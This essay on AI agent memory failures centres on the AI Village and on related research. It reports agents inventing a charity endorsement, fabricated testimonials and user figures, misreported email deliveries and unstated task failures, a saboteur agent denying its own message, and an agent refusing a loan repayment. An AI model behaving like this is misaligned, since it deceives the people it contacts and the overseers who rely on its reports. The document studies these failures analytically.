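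The agents could be careful with other records. In February 2026 they expanded a log of Village events from 276 entries to 487 in one day, according to AI Digest's *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)*. Many entries had dates in January 2025, before the Village existed, and the agents corrected them using dates from the transcripts. Checking whether the contact list had ever existed would have been harder, because the transcripts were full of agents talking about it and anyone who counted mentions would have concluded that it was real.

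Kozobarich says that agents usually accept human corrections, but that trouble arises when a correction contradicts the group's own history. Such a conflict arose again in a game in which some agents were secret saboteurs. The agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had a technical failure, and the others voted it out as a suspect. The next day an organiser explained that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one later wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

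In the same game, the group came to doubt an accurate record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Some agents couldn't find the message, and the agent that first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information.

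## AI Village: a rejection recorded as an endorsement

The imaginary contact list mostly wasted the agents' own time, but another error reached outsiders. In late October 2025, agents in the AI Village told charities that Heifer International, a large anti-poverty organisation, had tested and adopted a tool the agents had built, when Heifer had turned it down.

### The screener and the replies

On 20 October the organisers asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. The agents decided to build a benefits screener, a web page that helps people find out which aid programmes they qualify for. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) describes days of failed attempts to put it online before Claude Opus 4.1 produced a working version, which covered more than 15 programmes in six countries. Reddit then blocked the agents from advertising it there. On 28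 October Gemini 2.5 Pro called for a switch to email, and by the end of the day the agents had written to more than 50 organisations.

Apart from automatic acknowledgements, only Heifer answered. Tekofsky reports that different representatives replied to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that both replies were explicit rejections. Opus accepted its rejection calmly. Sonnet wrote in its reasoning that Heifer had "politely declined" but that the answer "shows they read and reviewed our tool". It told the other agents that Heifer had declined the screener but "validated" it, and called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product.

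A reply suggests that someone read the email, but not that they opened the tool. Kozobarich thinks the rejection was probably automated, in which case perhaps nobody at Heifer read even the email. Sonnet was probably sincere at this stage, since its reasoning roughly matches its message to the others.

### How the claim grew

Over dozens of emails, the agents made Heifer's supposed support sound stronger and stronger. The table lists the versions in the order Tekofsky presents them. She doesn't date the emails, so some of the milder ones may have come later.

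| Agent | What it said Heifer had done |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Declined the tool but "validated" it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Found the tool "valuable" |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tested how fast it loaded |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Had its Senior Director test it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fully adopted it, with one or two other charities about to follow |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Adopted it and praised its potential for addiction recovery programmes |
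| Claude Opus 4.1 | Validated it and begun "deploying globally" |

The claim about loading speed had some basis, because o3 had tested it, but Sonnet 4.5 credited Heifer with the test in an email to another charity, GiveDirectly. The details in the later versions were invented, and nothing in either reply supports them. Kozobarich quotes an even more specific version, without naming the agent, which said that Heifer's teams were using the screener to check more than 100 million people and had cut manual screening time by 90%.

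On 29 October, agents were already citing Heifer and "TODAY ONLY" deadlines in follow-up emails. According to Kozobarich, they also wrote the endorsement into memory as essential to include in all future outreach. This turned a false statement into a task, as Gemini's goal of finding Tea had, and an agent is less likely to question a task.

A weaker version of the claim also appears in the Village's public history. The day-by-day summary on AI Digest's page says that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener". Another instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote this summary, and it may have repeated what the agents said or independently drawn the same conclusion from the rejection.

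The history may also rely on a false claim by Opus 4.1. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.1*, a profile that Sonnet 4.5 also summarised, credits the agent with completing a game of Mahjongg Solitaire. Tekofsky writes that Opus claimed to be winning at Mahjong but never matched any pieces. If both accounts describe the same game, the profile is wrong to say that Opus completed it.

### The two entries in Opus 4.1's memory

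Opus 4.1 had enough information to doubt the endorsement, because its memory, which the harness included in every prompt, contained both the rejection it had received and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof. Tekofsky found nothing else in the memory that could explain its emails, and no stated intention to lie or exaggerate in any Claude agent's reasoning. She considers the most obvious explanation to be "doublethink", in which the models held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

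But Opus could have believed both entries. Heifer had sent two replies, so an agent that trusted Sonnet could suppose that one representative had said no and another had praised the tool. Tekofsky finds it understandable that Opus at first combined the two, because it had no reason to expect Sonnet to be wrong. The entry about social proof also accurately recorded what Sonnet had said.

Opus could have caught the mistake if the entry had included the text of Heifer's reply to Sonnet. The Village later adopted a similar rule for its census of the world's AI agents, which began in November 2026. Each census record needs a link that a human can open. AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* describes Sonnet checking records against that rule, and also says that Sonnet keeps trusting notes in its own memory that turn out to be false.

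Opus may also have been too ready to go along with other agents, but its record of agreeing to requests is weak evidence of this. AI Digest calculates that it agreed to 97% of the 34 requests other agents made of it. Agreeing to do something is different from believing a claim, and the others agreed to 94% of Opus's requests, so Opus was not unusually compliant.

Another possibility is that Opus 4.1 lost track of which agent had heard what from Heifer. *The best lack all conviction*, an essay about the Village, observes that the Claude models there seem bad at telling each other apart. Haiku 4.5, for example, published a post about being new to the Village weeks after it had joined, apparently copying Opus 4.5's introduction. If Opus 4.1 mistook Sonnet's report for its own experience, it would have had even less reason to question the report.

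None of this explains the claim "deploying globally". Neither entry in Opus's memory said that Heifer was using the screener at all. Even if Opus trusted Sonnet completely and saw no contradiction, it had no grounds for the claim and must have added it while writing the emails.

### Inventions without the Heifer note

On 3 November, the agents started on their next goal, which was to create a popular daily puzzle game. They built a clone of Connections, a word game from The New York Times, and emailed journalists, podcast hosts and other possible players. This time no mistaken message from Sonnet 4.5 misled the others, but the Claude agents still made things up.

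In most cases their emails were truthful at first and became less so after the first five to ten, according to Tekofsky. But Sonnet 4.5 claimed in its first emails to have followed one YouTuber's channel "for years". Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using the game as a warm-up in class. Sonnet 3.7 made up teacher testimonials and player numbers. The game had drawn only 25 visitors by the end, according to AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*.

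Sonnet 3.7's only reasoning about its figures was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which explains their purpose but not their source. Promotional emails usually include testimonials and user numbers, and a model writing one may make them up if it has none. That would explain why the claims the agents invented so often flattered their own product.

Haiku 4.5 falsely told people that major healthcare organisations across the country had deployed the game. AI Digest reports that Haiku had been emailing healthcare organisations' wellness programmes, so it may have counted the people it had contacted as users, much as Sonnet had turned a rejection into a review.

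Agents also exaggerate when they are not promoting anything. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a test of 11 agents on tasks that they could not fully complete, for example because a tool was broken or a file was unavailable. The agents often guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source, then gave a confident answer without mentioning the problem. Several created a fake file. In the Village, Sonnet 3.7 similarly reported that it had programmed a controller for wheeled robots, although it had run no tests and had no robot.

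The puzzle-game emails suggest that the agents would probably have made false claims in the poverty campaign even without Sonnet's message about Heifer. The message gave them a shared subject, which explains why several agents invented support from the same charity. The pressure to persuade is a better explanation for why their claims of support kept growing.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. All seven emails it wrote were truthful, and Tekofsky named it the most honest agent in the Village so far. But the Claude agents began to drift from the truth only at about their seventh email. Gemini had also been locked out of its email for much of the poverty campaign, so it probably wrote most or all of the seven for the puzzle game and may never have had to decide what to say about Heifer. Sending few emails did not guarantee honesty, since GPT-5 also sent only seven, yet repeated the Heifer claim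 and made up endorsements. Gemini was less reliable about its own work, and often blamed software bugs for its misplaced clicks.

### How many emails arrived

In about two weeks, the four Claude agents tried to send around 300 emails for the two projects, and most contained false statements. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, quotes an earlier version of Tekofsky's article, in which she wrote that the agents "sent" about 300. She later changed this to "attempted to send".

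The agents' own figures were higher. For the puzzle game, they recorded that all 60 of Haiku's healthcare emails had been delivered and that only six of 29 emails to technology and gaming contacts had bounced. That makes 83 deliveries, which is hard to reconcile with a few dozen across both projects. The agents seem to have counted an email as delivered if no error message came back. If so, they recorded deliveries they had not observed. They then used the figures to decide which kinds of address to write to next.

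Willison objected that the team had concentrated on the errors and missed the real problem, which was letting agents send unsolicited email to strangers without a person reviewing it first. Such a review would also have been a good defence against the Heifer claim, because anyone who compared the emails with Heifer's replies would have seen that it was false.

The organisers did not tell the agents to stop sending unsolicited email until late December, after the programmer Rob Pike complained publicly about a thank-you message from Claude Opus 4.5. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, told Willison that they probably should have given that instruction during the poverty goal.

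### The search for stated intent

When Tekofsky published her article about the emails on 21 November 2025, the team had not noticed any "smoking gun", a case in which an agent's reasoning states an intention to lie and the agent then does so. The false claims by o3 and the Claude agents led the team to look more systematically. Tekofsky reports in her review of the year that they reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' written reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it would fabricate something and then did, such as giving fake web addresses or reporting actions it had never taken.

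The earlier statement described what the team had happened to notice, and the review showed that this was a poor guide to what was in the logs. The review did not settle whether the agents had been sincere about Heifer, because Tekofsky doesn't say that any of the 64 cases came from the outreach emails.

Dividing 64 by 109,000 gives about one in 1,700, which makes lying look rarer than it was because most of the summaries were probably about moments when the agents had nothing to lie about. An agent deciding where to click has little occasion to deceive anyone, and during its time in the Village, Opus 4.1 performed 21,206 computer actions, such as clicks and keystrokes, and sent 7,331 chat messages.

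The 64 cases also leave out any lie that the agent did not acknowledge in its reasoning, or that was missing from the summary of that reasoning. None of the Heifer emails that Tekofsky examined would count, however false they were. But the review could have included some harmless cases, such as an agent that planned to use a placeholder address and later forgot to replace it. And since the Village runs only one instance of each model, a single agent with a bad habit could account for many of the 64.

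Researchers can measure a rate if they decide in advance what to count. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 agents gather resources in a simulation. The agents' prompts did not mention deception. When the agents' goals were fully aligned, 28.65% of their messages were deceptive, compared with 21.65% when they were competing. These percentages apply only to that simulation.

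*When Agents Lie* measures how often agents plan their deception. Its agents made a private plan, publicly announced what they would do, and then acted. When they broke their word, they had usually written in the private plan that they would. This was true in more than 90% of cases in the conditions with the most deception. However, asking for a plan may itself encourage agents to plan a deception. Shi and colleagues designed their simulation partly to test whether such results come from the agents or from the procedure.

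To calculate a comparable figure for the Village, someone would first have to find the false statements. They could check each of the roughly 300 emails, then read the reasoning behind every false one to see whether the agent had said it was making something up.

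## AI Village in 2026: agents rebuild their memory

In the third week of May 2026, the agents in the AI Village ran YouTube channels, and Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed the others' videos scene by scene. It sent duplicate feedback despite a rule in its memory, which led it to conclude that "rules in memory don't run themselves". The same memory had worked well for tracking unfinished work. That makes sense, because an agent starting a session looks for something to do and will use a list of open tasks, but writing a message doesn't prompt it to look for an earlier one.

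Opus 4.7 was not the only agent with this problem. AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V3.2 sending Claude Opus 4.5 the same check-in about six times. DeepSeek mistook Day 416 of the Village for Day 417, and Opus 4.5 kept correcting it.

Opus 4.7 made its diagnosis on 25 May, when the organisers gave the agents one day, about four hours of running time, to improve their memories. The agents could not change the harness. The organisers suggested that they read about current methods and consider storing notes elsewhere, but warned that they would have to remember to use those notes.

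Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote AI Digest's summary of the day, and the summary has a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. The chat messages it quotes word for word, including Opus 4.7's diagnosis, are fairly safe to rely on. Most of its figures and its descriptions of the agents' tools have no other source.

### A short file and a large archive

Most agents settled on keeping a short text in the memory that the harness includes in every session and moving the rest of their notes to a repository on GitHub, a site for storing code and documents. They called the short text a "bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and loads everything else.

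Opus 4.7 also divided its principles between two files. It put seven rules, phrased as commands, in "load_bearing.md" to read every session, and the failures behind them in "lessons.md" to open when needed. This saves space in the prompt while still letting an agent that doubts a rule look up where it came from.

GPT-5.5 proposed that agents turn any rule that guards against a serious mistake into a checklist, a script or an action with a definite trigger. It wrote a script, "pre_send_chat.py", that requires a four-field note before each message and blocks duplicates. AI Digest doesn't list the fields. The agents could not alter the harness, so nothing forced them to run the script, and an agent that forgot about it could still post directly. The required price checks in Project Vend likewise depended on Claudius carrying them out.

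Other agents worked on finding what they had stored. They agreed on a common index format, "inventory.yaml", so that each could see what the others had saved. Claude Opus 4.6 built a scanner that eventually found at least 118 items in ten repositories. Opus 4.7 listed 23 items of its own and wrote tests to check whether it could retrieve them. The tests reportedly caught real defects, though AI Digest gives no examples.

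AI Digest presents the similar designs as independent discoveries. They were probably less independent than that, since the agents shared chat rooms and read about the same field, and many came from the same company.

### The 7,500-character minimum

According to AI Digest, Opus 4.5 compressed its memory by 93%, from "7k" to 500 words, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compressed its own by 95%, from "18k" to 823 words. These percentages are right only if "7k" and "18k" are also word counts. Sonnet 4.5's short version seems to be a 6,486-character text that AI Digest mentions later. If so, and if "18k" is a character count, Sonnet 4.5's reduction was 64%.

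It is also unclear whether the long memories went away. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to replace a memory of about 13,500 characters with one of about 4,000. It called this a 50% test, although the new text was only about 30% as long. The harness rejected the text as shorter than the 7,500-character minimum. Gemini concluded that the minimum applies only when a memory has outgrown its maximum length and the agent has to rewrite it. In an ordinary consolidation the agent adds an entry to its existing memory, which is why Sonnet 4.5's 6,486 characters had gone through.

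But if Sonnet 4.5 was only adding an entry, its old memory was still in the prompt and the total had grown. AI Digest doesn't say whether Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 later removed the older text. Neither could have had a 500-word memory after a rewrite, because 500 words is about 3,000 characters.

A log of written reasoning published by AI Digest supports Gemini's main finding. Four days later, a temporary agent that the others had trained to lead them reminded itself, while rewriting its memory, that the new text had to reach 7,500 characters and would replace the old memory exactly. This confirms the minimum for rewrites, but not Gemini's claim that ordinary consolidation has none.

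The log also shows a problem that the memory day had not dealt with. In two rewrites, the leader noticed that its existing memory broke off mid-sentence, at a different place each time. It decided to "complete that thought". If the missing words were no longer in its context, it could only guess them, and the finished sentence would look as reliable as the rest of the memory.

### Forgetting and false entries

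Most of the remedies deal with forgetting, or with accurate notes that an agent ignores. The archive keeps details that a rewrite would lose, the short file puts the most important rules in front of the agent, and the script applies a rule when it matters. None of them checks whether a note is true. A retrieval test shows only that the agent can find an entry, so if the four agents of 2025 had filed o3's imaginary contact list in an archive like this, they would have passed a test on it. A false rule in a file that an agent reads every session could do more harm than one buried in a long memory.

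A few of the remedies could help with false entries indirectly. DeepSeek designed a system to prevent confusion about dates, which an agent can check against its computer's clock. GPT-5.4 sorted its memory into five categories, including one for public communications. If it copied its sent messages there, it could check later claims against them. An archive can also hold original documents, such as the rejection from Heifer International that the agents had misreported as an endorsement.

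A careless check can create an error. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7*, a profile written by Claude Sonnet 5.5, describes Opus 4.7 publicly correcting a comment it believed it had invented. The comment was real and appeared on the second page of a list. Opus 4.7 had to retract the correction, and later published a post called "Third Retraction In Four Days".

The saboteur game of March 2026 produced a false entry that none of these systems would have stopped. According to AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026), every agent secretly rolled a die each morning, and any agent that rolled a one spent the day trying to slip references to eggs into a video game the group was building. The others could vote out a suspect, who then moved to a separate chat room until the end-of-day debriefing.

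When the agent running in Claude Code had a technical failure, the other agents voted it out, and they let the vote stand even after an organiser explained that the failure was real. One of them then recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". This suspicion was reasonable on the day of the vote, because a saboteur had reason to make excuses, but it contradicted what the organiser had since told them.

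Kozobarich is the only source for the entry and doesn't say which agent wrote it or what else was in its memory. The agent may have remembered the vote and the suspicion but not the explanation, so it could have been sincere. A better archive would still have preserved the accusation. The agent needed to revise its account when the correction arrived, but ordinary consolidation adds new text to the end, so an accusation and its correction can both remain in memory.

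Suspicious agents could also find evidence that wasn't there. Kozobarich reports that in the same game, DeepSeek assigned the letters E and G to irregular spaces in GPT-5's code and read out "EGGEEEGEEGGEEG". The spacing contained no such message, but the agents voted GPT-5 out.

### Whether the agents used the new systems

The idea of checking for duplicates lasted at least until the end of the week. The temporary leader had the agents in its room build a shared toolkit. According to the leader's memory log, Opus 4.7 wrote a module that compares a draft with recent messages. The module uses Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items two texts share (here presumably words) by the number of distinct items across both. Two messages that share eight of their nine distinct words score 0.89, above the module's threshold of 0.7. A message that repeated the same point in different words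 would score much lower and get through.

This is a better safeguard than a rule in memory, because the module checks the chat and can find a message that the agent has forgotten sending. GPT-5.5 wrote a similar check. AI Digest's *Finetune your leader!* (2026) reports that the finished toolkit passed 41 tests. Those tests show that the code works, but not that any agent ran it before posting.

Agents in the other room spent that week on projects of their own choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran nine tests of what survives consolidation and reported that facts survived completely, patterns survived at 65 to 75%, and "felt texture" didn't survive at all. These numbers deserve little weight, because Haiku was testing a process in which agents choose what to write down, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure "felt texture". Perfect survival of facts also doesn't match what happened to other agents.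 AI Digest's profile *Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the agent admitted it had "genuinely forgotten" its goal of gaining newsletter subscribers until an organiser reminded it. The profile, also written by Sonnet 5.5, dates the reminder to 12 June, when the agent's room officially had a different goal, so the date may be wrong.

In June, four agents organised a public evening in San Francisco. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a one-page guide for helpers and Gemini 3.5 Flash immediately announced the same file, because both had done the job. This happened several times that day. A script that compares an agent's messages with its own earlier ones would not have helped, since the duplication was between agents. During a live demonstration, Kimi K2.6 stopped responding and missed its turn, which it later attributed to having "consolidated with stale memory"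 partway through.

Retrieval worked well the same evening. Opus 4.8 spotted two spam messages on a page where guests could post, but Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was handling the clean-up, was paused. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working in the other chat room, used the history search to read about the problem, found the moderation key in a configuration file and hid the messages. It was following events as they happened, though, which is easier than remembering to consult a note from weeks earlier.

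Kozobarich found that agents in the Village write exhaustive records but fail to return to them. They write guides for newcomers but don't tell them the guides exist, and they record lessons they later have to relearn. A search tool did not change this much. She compares this behaviour with TerraLingua, a study in which agents in a simulated world could leave written artefacts for their successors. Information became more stable when later agents read, changed and combined these artefacts, while unused artefacts had little effect. Encouraging agents to be more creative increased the number of artefacts in the short term but made the society less stable.

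Her observation fits what little is visible of the May systems later on. In November, the part of Opus 4.7's memory shown in its profile included an instruction that the "first tool after consolidate" should be the "actual task". An agent that follows this instruction has no obvious moment to open a file of rules first. Opus 4.7 may have copied the seven rules into its prompt or stopped using them. AI Digest says Opus 4.7 has a real talent for diagnosing its own failures but has trouble changing its behaviour in time.

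Agents did go back to old records when the organisers gave them a reason to. On a November day set aside for reflection, Opus 4.5 cleared a backlog of six unanswered messages from people. The next day it searched its logs and found that its habit of producing huge amounts of text had begun earlier than it thought. Readers could get firmer evidence by using the Village's public transcripts to count how often each agent opened its memory repository after 25 May.

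### False beliefs after the memory day

While the other agents were building archives on 25 May, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that an attack had stopped it from writing files. AI Digest's summary attributes this to an ordinary disk problem. The week before, Gemini had complained of "active sabotage", and an organiser had explained that the cause was a fixable fault in a tool.

Gemini had plenty of records. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" in which Gemini logged "irrefutable proof" of an intelligent adversary in its system. Better storage would only have made the manifesto easier to find. Gemini gave up its belief in the adversary on 22 June, after the organisers asked the whole Village to help. It talked with the other agents and ran basic network diagnostics, which disproved the theory, according to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026).

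In August, a change to one line of memory may have affected real people. Opus 4.6 had borrowed play money on Manifold, a prediction market, and on 6 August, the day before the loan was due, it was considering selling bets at a loss to repay it. Then someone broke into its account and sent most of the money away. According to floomf2653's reconstruction from replays in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, GLM-5.2, an agent assigned to look after the other agents' well-being, began to describe requests for repayment as a coordinated pressure campaign. Half an hour after GLM-5.2's warning to the group, Opus 4.6 changed "IGNORE ALL SPAM" in its memory to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". The next day it said it would not repay the lender even if someone gave it the full amount.

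floomf2653 thinks this edit was probably the point at which Opus 4.6 turned against repaying. The timing supports that, and if it is right, some rules in memory do have a strong effect without a script. But Opus 4.6 also gave a financial reason, that paying would wreck its balance and defeat its goal, and it might have refused without the note.

Opus 4.5 had meanwhile passed on a request that Opus 4.6 send all its money to the lender. When Opus 4.6 refused, Opus 4.5 told two of the people involved but forgot to tell a third. The next morning it opened its conversation with that third person, saw only the request, and did not remember writing it. By then the agents had agreed that outsiders were putting pressure on Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.5 suspected that someone had impersonated it. It trusted its memory over the messages in its own account, which were the better record of what it had done. GLM-5.2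 accepted the alarm as another instance of the pattern it was tracking, and three agents included the supposed impersonation in a draft article before floomf2653 showed them from the replays that Opus 4.5 had sent the messages itself.

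## What the cases share and where they differ

In most of these failures, an agent kept acting on a mistake long after it could have discovered it. The table compares nine of them. In two, the floor switch and the handbook, the agent had written a sound note and then deleted it or failed to look it up.

| Case | Where the error came from | Where it was stored | Why it lasted | Cost | What ended it |
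|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Cerulean's southern wall | Unclear | Knowledge base | There was always more wall to try | The run | The run ended |
| Claude and Mt. Moon | Wrong guess after a blackout | Goal list, strategy file | Each blackout looked like progress | More than 40 hours | Claude tried the cave again, perhaps because of the critic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and the floor switch | Deletion of a sound note | Memory files | No other record of what a switch looks like | An unknown part of several months | Unknown |
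| Gemini and the Tea | Memory of another version of the game | Goals, probably summaries | Each failed search suggested another place | "Many, many hours" | Unknown |
| Claudius and the security meeting | Invention | Notes | No known correction | A false explanation to staff | Unknown |
| Luna and the handbook | Failure to retrieve a sound note | Storage outside the context window | Nothing prompted Luna to look | Lateness handled without the policy | Andon Labs told Luna to search |
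| The 93 contacts | Invention by o3, perhaps a placeholder | Chat, an empty file, probably memories | Agents repeated one another | About eight hours of running time | The agents dropped the belief, for unknown reasons |
| Heifer's endorsement | Claude Sonnet 4.5's reading of a rejection | Agents' memories | It helped to persuade people | False claims to charities | A new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's adversary | Ordinary technical faults | A "manifesto" | Each new fault looked like proof | At least four weeks of suspicion | Network tests |

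We mostly infer why the errors lasted from the order of events. How they ended is better documented, where we know it at all, and the correction was usually prompted by something outside the notes, such as a request from staff or a test of the network. We don't know of any case among the nine in which an agent found its error just by rereading its notes.

### Five sources of error

Some false entries came from misreading the screen, as when Claude mistook an ordinary house for the Pokémon Center. Gemini's false belief about the Tea came from its training, and Claude's belief that it had crossed Mt. Moon came from a guess about where it had woken up. One error can also have several sources. In the AI Village, o3 often filled gaps with placeholders, and other agents trusted its claims. The contact list may have started as one of these placeholders, which the other three agents then accepted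 because o3 had told them about it.

These sources of error differ in whether the agent had any doubt to record. An agent that guesses or fills in a placeholder can know that it hasn't checked, so it could say so in its note. A model that misreads a screen or misremembers a game may have no doubt at all. More careful wording would therefore help with guesses and placeholders, but not with misreadings or errors from training.

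### Hearsay stored as fact

The usual explanation for such cases is that an agent drops a claim's source and uncertainty when it condenses its notes, then later reads the claim as fact. This could well explain the contact list. It fits Heifer's endorsement less closely, because Claude Opus 4.1 still had its own rejection in memory when it wrote its emails. It doesn't fit Luna's handbook at all.

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested the explanation directly on mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract facts from conversations and store them for an agent. Kwon gave both products five versions of a casual remark about a promotion, which implied that a user named Alice was now an administrator. Both stored every version as a flat statement that Alice was an administrator. A plain store that saved each message word for word kept the tentative phrasing. Kwon also tried four models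 as the extractor in mem0, and each removed the doubt from at least four of the five versions.

In a second test, five models had to grant or refuse access requests from Alice, a "viewer" with fewer rights than an administrator. When the memory listed her as an administrator without qualification, every model wrongly granted 81% of the requests. When it listed her as "probably" an administrator, the two Claude models granted none and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. Adding that the unqualified claim came from a user made little difference, except with Claude Haiku 4.5, whose rate fell from 81% to 47%. A forged reference to a "system of record" led to no more wrongly granted requests than giving no source.

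The loss of doubt therefore did much more damage than the loss of the source. This weakens the case for recording who said what, which seems an obvious remedy after the contact list. A note reading "o3 says there is a list" would have helped an agent trace the claim, but Kwon's results suggest that many models would have acted on it as if it read "there is a list". Even "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models.

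The same thing happened even when no one had made a false remark. In some of Kwon's conversations, Alice had been an administrator but lost the role in a session that the memory product never received. Nothing in the outdated entry showed its age, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

Warnings on the notes were poor protection. Models often ignored an "unverified" label next to a confident statement. An instruction to distrust the memory stopped the wrong decisions, but only because the agents then referred every request to someone else, even when the memory was right. But all three models that Kwon tested made the right decisions once they had a second source, a reliable directory they could check. A Pokémon agent can check its notes against the screen, which may be why qingze's instruction to treat notes as "past guesses" did not stop Claude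 Fable 5 from acting.

Kwon built these scenarios to expose the problem, so the percentages don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. Agents also don't always act on confidently worded notes. Claude wrote that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed" there was no way through the eastern barrier but kept trying to get through.

### Conclusions without their evidence

In a related experiment, *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether models could fix an error when someone corrected them. It led models into a simple mistake, such as pricing nine $2 pens at $27, which made a shopping bill $55 instead of $46. The model then received a note from the earlier conversation and a correction that named the mistake without giving the answer. The model could work out the total again if the note listed the items and prices. If the note held only the wrong total, the correction was useless, and padding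 the note with neutral text didn't help.

Four of the eight models confidently repeated the wrong total, although they would have declined to answer if their memory had been empty. The OpenAI and Anthropic models mostly admitted that they couldn't tell. But when the output format required an answer, they gave the old figure in 72% to 100% of cases. They never gave it when their memory was empty.

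Claude at Mt. Moon was in a similar position. It had kept its conclusion but not the route notes, and it could not abstain because the game waits for the next button press. The comparison is imperfect because Claude could explore to collect new evidence, while Kwon's models had only the note.

### Recording, updating and using memories

These experiments concentrate on one kind of failure. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test that checks each stage of a memory system separately to show where it goes wrong. Earlier tests mostly asked questions at the end and marked the answers, so a wrong answer could mean that the system had stored something false, failed to update an entry, or misused a correct one.

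It uses conversations between an AI assistant and 20 simulated users, whose jobs, health and tastes change over 10 to 20 years. The conversations contain 14,948 facts for the system to store or update, and there are 3,467 questions about them. One version averages about 160,000 tokens per user, and another adds irrelevant conversation to reach a million.

On the shorter version, the systems stored 15% to 74% of the new facts they should have, and what they stored scored 32% to 62% for accuracy. They correctly updated 5% to 62% of the facts that changed. They answered 35% to 67% of the questions correctly and gave wrong or invented answers to 15% to 30%. They left the rest unanswered because memories were missing.

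Nearly all the updating errors were omissions. The systems made a wrong change in at most 1.15% of cases, but missed between 37% and 94% of the changes. Chen and colleagues warn against reading the low figure as a sign of care, since a system can't wrongly update a fact it never stored. Missed updates produce stale entries, which are rare among the public cases. This may be because Pokémon cave layouts mostly stay the same, or because an outdated note is less interesting to report than an invented meeting.

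HaluMem also includes a close parallel to o3's contact list. In some conversations the assistant says something false about the user, who neither confirms nor denies it. MemOS, which stored the most real facts, ignored only 45% of these false claims. Memobase ignored 81%, but it stored only 15% of the real facts. An agent that records more of what it is told will probably record more unconfirmed claims too.

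HaluMem tests products that take notes on other people's conversations. An agent that records its own actions may make different mistakes, so these percentages can't substitute for the missing figures on Claude or the Village.

### How much the notes caused

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) changed agents' notes while keeping everything else the same. They left 13 copies of an agent running Claude Opus 4.7, the model that finished Pokémon Red, on a simulated island for 30 hours each. The island had blocks, a rock and a ring, and the agents had no task. Every hour the harness cleared the context window and reset the island, so only the agent's files carried over. The agents received the position and shape of each object as text, so they could not misread a picture.

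Each agent then had an hour for each of four tasks, as did 13 agents with blank notes. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the newcomers. The experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. But the experienced agents were no better at building a single tall tower, and two of them built shorter ones than any newcomer did.

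The researchers suspected false notes, so they picked three experienced agents, erased every mention of one belief from each agent's files, and ran the edited agents five times on each task. One agent had falsely recorded that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and had to throw them. Its towers became significantly taller once the entry was gone. Another agent lost a correct note on how to make extra blocks by throwing the rock hard. It went from six towers to two, and its other scores did not change.

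Even a correct note can make an agent's results worse if it leads the agent away from a better method. A third agent lost a correct note about throwing in mid-jump, and then took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the highest point. But it got more objects onto that point in total, apparently because it went back to placing them, which was slower but more reliable.

This is strong evidence that an agent's own false note can hold it back, and poor eyesight cannot explain the result. Because the researchers chose which notes to erase, we can't infer how much a typical note matters. *StateWise* (2026) covers more cases, comparing 150 tasks with a correct memory record, with one error in that record, and with the record removed. The single error substantially impaired performance and led to unsafe actions. Removing the record reduced the harm but left the agent without information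 it needed. Likewise, deleting "cleared Mt. Moon" would not have restored Claude's route notes.

Other experiments found that notes had surprisingly little influence. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, altered what agents carried over from earlier tasks, using four agent designs and nine test environments. Damaging the full records of past attempts usually made agents do worse, but corrupting the condensed lessons or swapping them for irrelevant ones hardly changed performance. In one design, agents had only condensed lessons. Removing these hurt performance, but replacing them with meaningless symbols made little difference.

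The content of the notes probably explains much of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the condensed lessons were vague. But the island agents' notes described or ruled out a particular technique, and "cleared Mt. Moon" recorded where Claude was. Most notes in the public cases are similarly specific, so they may have had more influence than general lessons do.

Agents may also leave their notes unread. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained small models on long tasks. A model with six special memory tools tried to use them in 53 of 261,941 responses. Another model kept its notes in ordinary files, and even late in training it saved, retrieved and used a note by choice in 21% of tasks. These results make Luna's neglect of its handbook less surprising.

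### Other explanations

Poor vision clearly contributed to the Pokémon failures. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), only the three proprietary models with vision reached the first badge in Pokémon Blue, though these models may have had other advantages. But poor vision can't explain Gemini's mistake about the Tea or the things Claudius and o3 made up.

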